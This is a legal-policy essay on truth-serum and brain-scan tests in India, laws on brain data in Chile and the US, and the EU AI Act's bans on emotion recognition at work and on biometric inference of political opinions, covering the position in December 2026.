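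Even if a person consents to a test, courts cannot admit the results, because the person does not consciously control the responses. But a court may admit evidence that the police find using the results. If a volunteer's test leads officers to a buried weapon, for example, prosecutors can use the weapon but not the brain recording.

Sharma had consented to the test, so a ban on forced tests alone would not have helped her. The second rule, on results, would have kept the BEOS reading out of her trial, assuming courts apply the reasoning about BEAP to BEOS, as they should.

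Consent is a weak protection for someone in police custody. Investigators told Giridharadas that many suspects agreed to BEOS because they expected it to spare them an aggressive interrogation. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, made a similar point after the ruling. The Supreme Court recognised that the police might obtain consent by threats or false promises of release, and told judges to look at all the circumstances. But a suspect who must return to the same police station may be too frightened to answer honestly if a magistrate asks about threats.

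### The 2025 decision

Thirteen years after the ruling, a High Court allowed a police officer to plan the tests that the Supreme Court had prohibited. A woman in the state of Bihar had disappeared in August 2022. Her sister told the police that the woman's husband, Amlesh Kumar, and his family had beaten her and demanded dowry. Kumar said his wife had got off a bus and never returned, but others accused in the case had reportedly confessed to throwing her into a river.

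When Kumar applied for bail, a police officer told the Patna High Court that she would arrange truth serum tests for all the accused and, if necessary, other witnesses. The High Court accepted this plan in November 2023, but the Supreme Court overturned the order on 9 June 2025. Justice Karol (2025), in *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar*, held that the order directly contradicted the 2010 ruling, and that a judge deciding on bail should not approve such an investigation in any case. The state argued that the police needed modern techniques, but the court replied that the police could not use them at the expense of constitutional rights.

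The court also ruled that judges may not convict someone solely on the basis of a voluntary truth serum test or information found through it. Accused people may ask to take the test when they present their defence at trial, but they have no absolute right to it, and the judge must check their consent and the safeguards before allowing it. The ruling rejected the Rajasthan High Court's view that taking the test was part of the right to present evidence.

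Karol cited an earlier order similar to the one in Bihar, from a Gujarat case in which a High Court had required lie detector, brain mapping and truth serum tests while considering bail. In *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, Pachauri (2025) asks how the Patna court could have justified its order when the Supreme Court had already established its position. Kumar had a lawyer who could take the case to the Supreme Court, but other suspects may take the test before anyone challenges the order.

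### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

The Indian ruling derived mental privacy from older rights, but some human rights experts want the law to protect the mind more directly. International law already guarantees freedom of thought, though courts have seldom interpreted it. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them, and not to have them impermissibly manipulated. He also proposed that it requires governments to create conditions in which people can think freely.

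International law allows governments to restrict how people express their beliefs, but not their freedom to hold them. If this absolute protection covers bodily tests of political opinion, a state could not justify such a test on national security grounds, and the Hefei device would be unlawful even if it measured loyalty perfectly. By contrast, privacy is a qualified right, so a court must weigh it against the state's reasons for restricting it.

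It is hard to decide what an absolute right should cover. People constantly infer one another's thoughts from faces, purchases and conversations, and the law cannot prohibit all of that. A memory of hiding a weapon differs from a political belief, although a brain test might look for either. Treating every memory as a protected thought would prevent the police from ever requiring a brain test, even to find a kidnapped child, but excluding memories would leave the suspect to rely on privacy and the right to silence.

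Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) argues for a broader right to cognitive liberty, meaning control over one's own brain and mental experiences. This right would combine freedom of thought, mental privacy and the right to make decisions about one's own mind, including whether to use technology to change it. Farahany accepts some monitoring at work. For example, she accepts that an employer may have good reason to check whether a lorry driver is falling asleep, provided that it collects only the information it needs to do so. Her position would permit some of the brain-sensing caps used on Chinese train drivers, but not using their recordings to judge a driver's attitude to the company.

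The danger of such a change in purpose is more than theoretical, since researchers are already trying to detect disloyal intentions with EEG. *An Investigation of Insider Threat Mitigation Based on EEG Signal Classification* describes a 2018 experiment in which Suh and Yim recorded the brain activity of people who were imagining receiving threats or money to act against their employer. The balance of fast and slow brain waves differed between those who agreed and those who refused, but an imagined choice in a laboratory is poor evidence of what an employee would do.

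Critics of new rights for the brain say existing law is enough. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), objected that some proposals were poorly defined and risked devaluing human rights by multiplying them. He preferred to develop existing rights. Other critics point out that data protection law can treat brain recordings as sensitive information without a special category, and that a phone's location or search history may reveal more about a person than a cheap headset.

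The 2010 ruling partly supports the critics, because the Indian judges protected mental privacy without creating a new right. However, that protection came only after years of litigation, and it mainly restrains the state. Ordinary privacy law often lets a company collect data if the person consents, which does little to protect an employee who fears losing a job. The stronger argument for new legislation is therefore that employers and police need clear limits, whether or not lawmakers call them new rights.

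### Laws on brain data

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment requires legislators to give particular protection to brain activity and information derived from it. It has no specific rule on employers or police questioning.

Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, soon tested it in court. He bought an Insight EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and complained that the company kept his brain data on its servers. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details before using customers' data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The judges held that research on such data required specific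 consent, which a customer does not give by accepting the terms of use.

The case concerned a customer who was free not to buy the headset. The ruling on consent could help an employee whose company reused brain recordings for another purpose. But it did not decide whether an employer could make wearing a headset a condition of the job.

Several American states have added brain data to their privacy laws, but the effects at work vary widely. Colorado did so in 2024, but its privacy law excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. It also covers brain data only if a company uses the data, or intends to, to identify someone. An employer that uses a headset to measure the loyalty of a worker whose identity it already knows would therefore fall outside the law on both grounds.

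California's law of the same year is more useful to workers because the state's main privacy statute covers employees and applicants. They can ask a business what information it holds about them and, in some circumstances, limit its use. But the law does not generally require consent before collection, and it does not apply to government agencies. Connecticut added brain data to its privacy law in 2025, but, like Colorado's, that law excludes people acting as employees.

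State laws also differ in what they protect. California and Colorado include measurements of the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while Connecticut covers only the central nervous system. Montana's 2025 law includes both but excludes effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. A law might therefore cover an EEG headset but not an eye-tracking lie detector, even if an employer used both to answer the same question. The federal lie detector law avoids this problem because it applies according to a test's purpose, but it covers only judgements about honesty.

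In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for transparency and explicit consent. It also addresses other bodily data from which someone might infer mental states, such as eye movements. This makes it more relevant than the American state laws to the tests employers use. But it is not binding, so workers cannot enforce it unless a government turns it into law.

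## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike UNESCO's recommendation. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorize people by using their biometric data to infer their politics, union membership, race, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban is not limited to workplaces.

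Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties followed that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG, a website on AI rules. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. For small firms the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €350,000. Each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry that tested its staff illegally might pay nothing.

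The Act does not define "emotion". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the most detailed guidance on the bans, but it is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the ban covers

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. According to the European Commission, such data can come from the face, voice, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat or EEG. Unlike Colorado's privacy law, the Act covers these measurements even if nobody uses them to identify the person. Written text is not biometric, so an employer could use software to look for resentment in staff emails without breaking this ban.

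The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. Its examples of banned uses include measuring employees' boredom and students' interest and attention, and it warns employers not to evade the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, because the Act treats them as physical states. An employer could therefore use a brain-sensing cap to detect a tired train driver, but not to read factory workers' moods.

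The Act also allows software to detect expressions, as long as the detection does not serve to infer emotions. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the example of a job interview, in which software may report that a candidate is smiling but not that the candidate is happy. A smile counter that managers used to measure enthusiasm would arguably be illegal, even if the software only counted smiles and left managers to draw the conclusion.

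The European Commission also defines the workplace broadly, to include shops, vehicles and video calls. In its view, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, because they have little power over a prospective employer. The ban applies to an employer even if the supplier's terms of use forbid emotion recognition.

The exceptions are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer could not justify emotion recognition as a way to prevent theft or fraud, as American shops and banks justified the polygraph. General stress monitoring is illegal, and so is software meant to detect burnout. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous machinery or chemicals, but only if no less intrusive method would work. The employer may not reuse the data to judge that person's performance.

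The Commission also allows a call centre to analyse employees' emotions to train them, as long as the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the employment relationship. Technology's Legal Edge points out that this exemption is not in the Act, so a court might reject it.

### Do deception and loyalty count as emotions?

Article 5(1)(f) mentions emotions but not intentions. In 2025 the European Commission argued that the ban should cover both, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition. It also listed lie detectors as one way police use emotion recognition. A liar intends to mislead, so on this reading a workplace lie detector that uses AI would be illegal.

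A year later, the Commission defined the scope of emotion recognition differently in draft guidance on systems that the Act regulates but does not ban. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) groups polygraphs with voice stress analysis, pupil measurement and the analysis of micro-expressions. According to the draft, these tools differ in purpose from emotion recognition because they infer deception, not states such as sadness or anger. But it adds that a lie detector may also count as emotion recognition if it treats fear as a sign of lying.

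If the draft is right, the legality of a workplace test could depend on the theory behind it. Software meant to detect a liar's fear would be illegal, while a pupil test said to measure mental effort might not be. That would be strange, because fear and mental effort can both widen the pupil, and the employer wants to know whether someone is lying in either case. The pupil test might be illegal anyway, because the Commission treats attention as covered by the ban, and mental effort seems closer to attention than to fatigue.

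No wording in the Act settles whether the ban covers lie detectors. The case for including them is stronger, because the Act justifies the ban by the weak science of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work, and both reasons apply equally to an employer's lie detector. A developer could argue that courts should read a ban with such large fines narrowly, and that the Act's examples of emotions, such as shame and amusement, are all feelings, unlike deception.

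Loyalty is not an emotion in the ordinary sense, but no sensor measures it directly. A device would normally score an emotion such as enthusiasm or gratitude and infer loyalty from it, and scoring the emotion would already break the ban. The ban is harder to apply to software that learns to classify people as loyal directly from raw EEG or video, without labelling any emotion. An employee could argue that such software infers an intention to stay faithful to the employer, but this argument would depend on the Commission's view that the ban covers intentions.

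### Four tests under the Act

If the Act does not ban a system, it may still class it as high-risk. Makers of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, but most of these duties do not apply yet.

| Test | Position under the Act | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that scores staff enthusiasm | Banned | Whether software that only counts smiles is exempt |
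| Pupil-based honesty test for job applicants | Banned or high-risk | Whether deception counts as an emotion or intention |
| Call-centre voice monitor | Banned for staff, high-risk for customers | How to treat staff whose voices it picks up incidentally |
| Device that scores loyalty to a party | Banned | Whether a government could claim a national security purpose |

The enthusiasm camera is the easiest case because the European Commission gives almost the same example, a supermarket that uses cameras to track whether its employees are happy.

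A pupil-based test such as EyeDetect is the hardest case to classify. If the ban does not cover it, the test counts as high-risk when an employer uses it for hiring. The European Commission applies that label to any AI assessment of a candidate that appreciably influences the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The maker could then sell the test in Europe if it met the requirements for high-risk systems. These include an appropriate level of accuracy, which would be difficult to demonstrate for job applicants because employers rarely find out who lied.

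Employers may use software to detect anger in a customer's voice, for example to transfer the call to someone more experienced, but not in an employee's. The Commission places systems that pick up employees by accident outside the ban if they are not aimed at staff and the organisation protects staff from harm. An example is a stadium camera that also films security guards. This reasoning is less persuasive for a call centre, where the employee is on every call and the software can often separate the two voices. The ban also does not clearly prevent an employer from using customers' anger to rate the employee.

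The legal status of a call monitor that looks for lies depends on who uses it. It would probably be high-risk if a benefits office used it as Britain's councils did, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The list's insurance entry covers only life and health policies, so a motor insurer's lie detector could be neither banned nor high-risk, unless it also counts as emotion recognition. Layered Voice Analysis probably would count, since its maker advertises emotional parameters.

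A device that scores loyalty to a party, like the one from Hefei, would break Article 5(1)(g) because it infers political opinions from biometric data. If an employer used it, it would probably break Article 5(1)(f) as well. The device would not have to work to be banned. The European Commission's examples of banned systems include one that merely "claims to be capable" of deducing a person's race from their voice. Even if the device only gives a score out of 100, it sorts people into categories once an official sets a pass mark.

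The developer could still build the device and test it in a laboratory, because the Act exempts research before a product's release, but not trials in real-world conditions. Article 5(1)(g) would not cover a company that tested its workers' loyalty to the company, since loyalty to an employer is not a political opinion. Whether it covers tests of loyalty to a country is less clear, because patriotism is often political, but a person can be loyal to a state while opposing its government.

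### Police, borders and national security

The Act classes AI lie detectors for police, migration and border authorities as high-risk but does not ban them, so a successor to iBorderCtrl could be legal. The authorities still need a basis in other EU or national law to use such a detector, as iBorderCtrl's communication plan recognised.

The maker of a police lie detector may check for itself that the product meets the requirements, but a maker of emotion recognition software must usually involve an independent body unless it follows recognised technical standards. The Commission's distinction between detecting lies and detecting emotions therefore affects who checks the product, as well as what an employer may do. The EU will keep a register of high-risk systems, but the public will not have access to the police and border entries.

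A police force is an employer, so it may not use emotion recognition on its own officers to judge their commitment. The Act is less clear on whether a force could use an AI polygraph on recruits, because it lists police polygraphs as high-risk without saying whom the police may test. The European Commission holds that the ban prevails when a workplace system falls under both the ban and the high-risk rules, but the ban applies to a polygraph only if it counts as emotion recognition.

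The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the European Commission, the exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. A European intelligence service could therefore test its staff with AI much as American agencies test theirs with the polygraph. If it used the same system for an ordinary police inquiry, the Act would apply to that use.

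The Court of Justice has described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Finding out who told a newspaper about a minister's expenses would not fit that description. But a government initially decides for itself whether its purpose is national security, and a secret service employee may struggle to challenge that decision.

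A traditional polygraph also falls outside the Act if an examiner reads the charts, because the Act covers only AI. Software that adds up the examiner's marks by fixed rules would probably fall outside it too, but a program that learned its scoring from past tests would probably be covered. An employer could therefore avoid the ban by using an older version of the same test, unless national law prevented it. The American law of 1988 avoids this gap by covering lie detectors whether or not they use AI. EU countries may adopt stricter rules to protect workers, and trade unions can negotiate them in collective agreements.

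### The campaign for a full ban

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the workplace ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. It would have required organisations to tell people when emotion recognition was being used on them, and classed lie detectors used in policing and migration as high-risk. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on almost all emotion recognition, with exceptions for uses such as health care. In November, more than 100 civil society organisations, including EDRi, also demanded a ban. Rights groups argued that the technology had no sound scientific basis, intruded on people's inner lives and could discriminate against disabled people and minorities.

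The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban emotion recognition by police and border authorities, at work and in education. National governments had agreed on a position in December 2022 with none of these bans. They wanted to leave room for police and border agencies to use such tools, and insisted on excluding national security from the law. Technology industry groups generally preferred duties based on risk to bans, which they feared would stop useful products along with harmful ones. The compromise of December 2023 kept the ban only for work and education.

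The reasons for banning emotion recognition at work also apply to policing and asylum, which the ban does not cover. Facial expressions are no easier to interpret in a police station than in an office, and a suspect or asylum seeker has even less power than an employee. Defenders of the compromise can reply that police answer to courts and that high-risk systems must meet accuracy standards. That reply is reasonable if outsiders can examine the results, but the Act lets makers of police lie detectors assess their own products, and iBorderCtrl's partners never published an error rate.

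### Why an employee's consent is rarely free

The bans contain no exception for people who agree to be tested. Consent matters for tests the bans don't cover, such as an ordinary polygraph, because those must still comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that relies on consent must show that the person gave it freely and could withdraw it without negative consequences. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power.

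In guidance from 2020, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, and that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of staff data. Consent could work, for example, when a film crew wants to record in part of an office and employees who do not want to appear can sit at similar desks elsewhere for the day. Employees could hardly refuse a loyalty test so freely, because refusing would itself look disloyal.

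An employer can instead claim a legitimate interest, such as preventing theft. It must show that the test is necessary and that its interest outweighs the employee's rights, which is difficult if the test is inaccurate or a less intrusive check would work. A legitimate interest alone is not enough to use data that reveal political opinions, because such data have stronger protection.

The European Commission confuses the matter by stating in a footnote that emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons will also require consent under data protection law. If employees can rarely consent freely, that requirement would make the exception almost unusable. An employer might more plausibly rely on its legal duty to keep staff safe than on consent.

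Data protection law restricted emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer service calls. The bank used the results to choose which unhappy customers to call back and to monitor the quality of its employees' work. It had not told callers about the analysis. The bank claimed a legitimate interest, but the authority found that the bank had not properly weighed that interest against people's rights.

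### The position in December 2026

The duties for most high-risk systems, including lie detectors and hiring tests, were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities that made compliance harder than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amending law added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force, so the bans on emotion recognition at work and on inferring political opinions still apply.

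The European Parliament reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave Brussels more time. If an authority uses an AI lie detector on travellers or suspects before December 2027, the detector's maker will not yet have had to prove, because of the delay, that it meets the Act's standard of accuracy.

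One safeguard did start on time, in August 2026. Organisations that lawfully use emotion recognition must now tell the people exposed to it, except when using some systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. A call centre that analyses its customers' anger can no longer tell them only that calls are recorded for training.

National authorities are responsible for enforcing the bans, but it is unclear whether any has yet acted against an employer for using emotion recognition on its staff. Some countries set up their authorities late, which would have made early cases less likely, so an absence of fines would not show that employers are obeying the law.

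The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems may also change. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft in September. The final text could settle how the Commission classifies a lie detector that measures mental effort instead of fear, although the Court of Justice could disagree.
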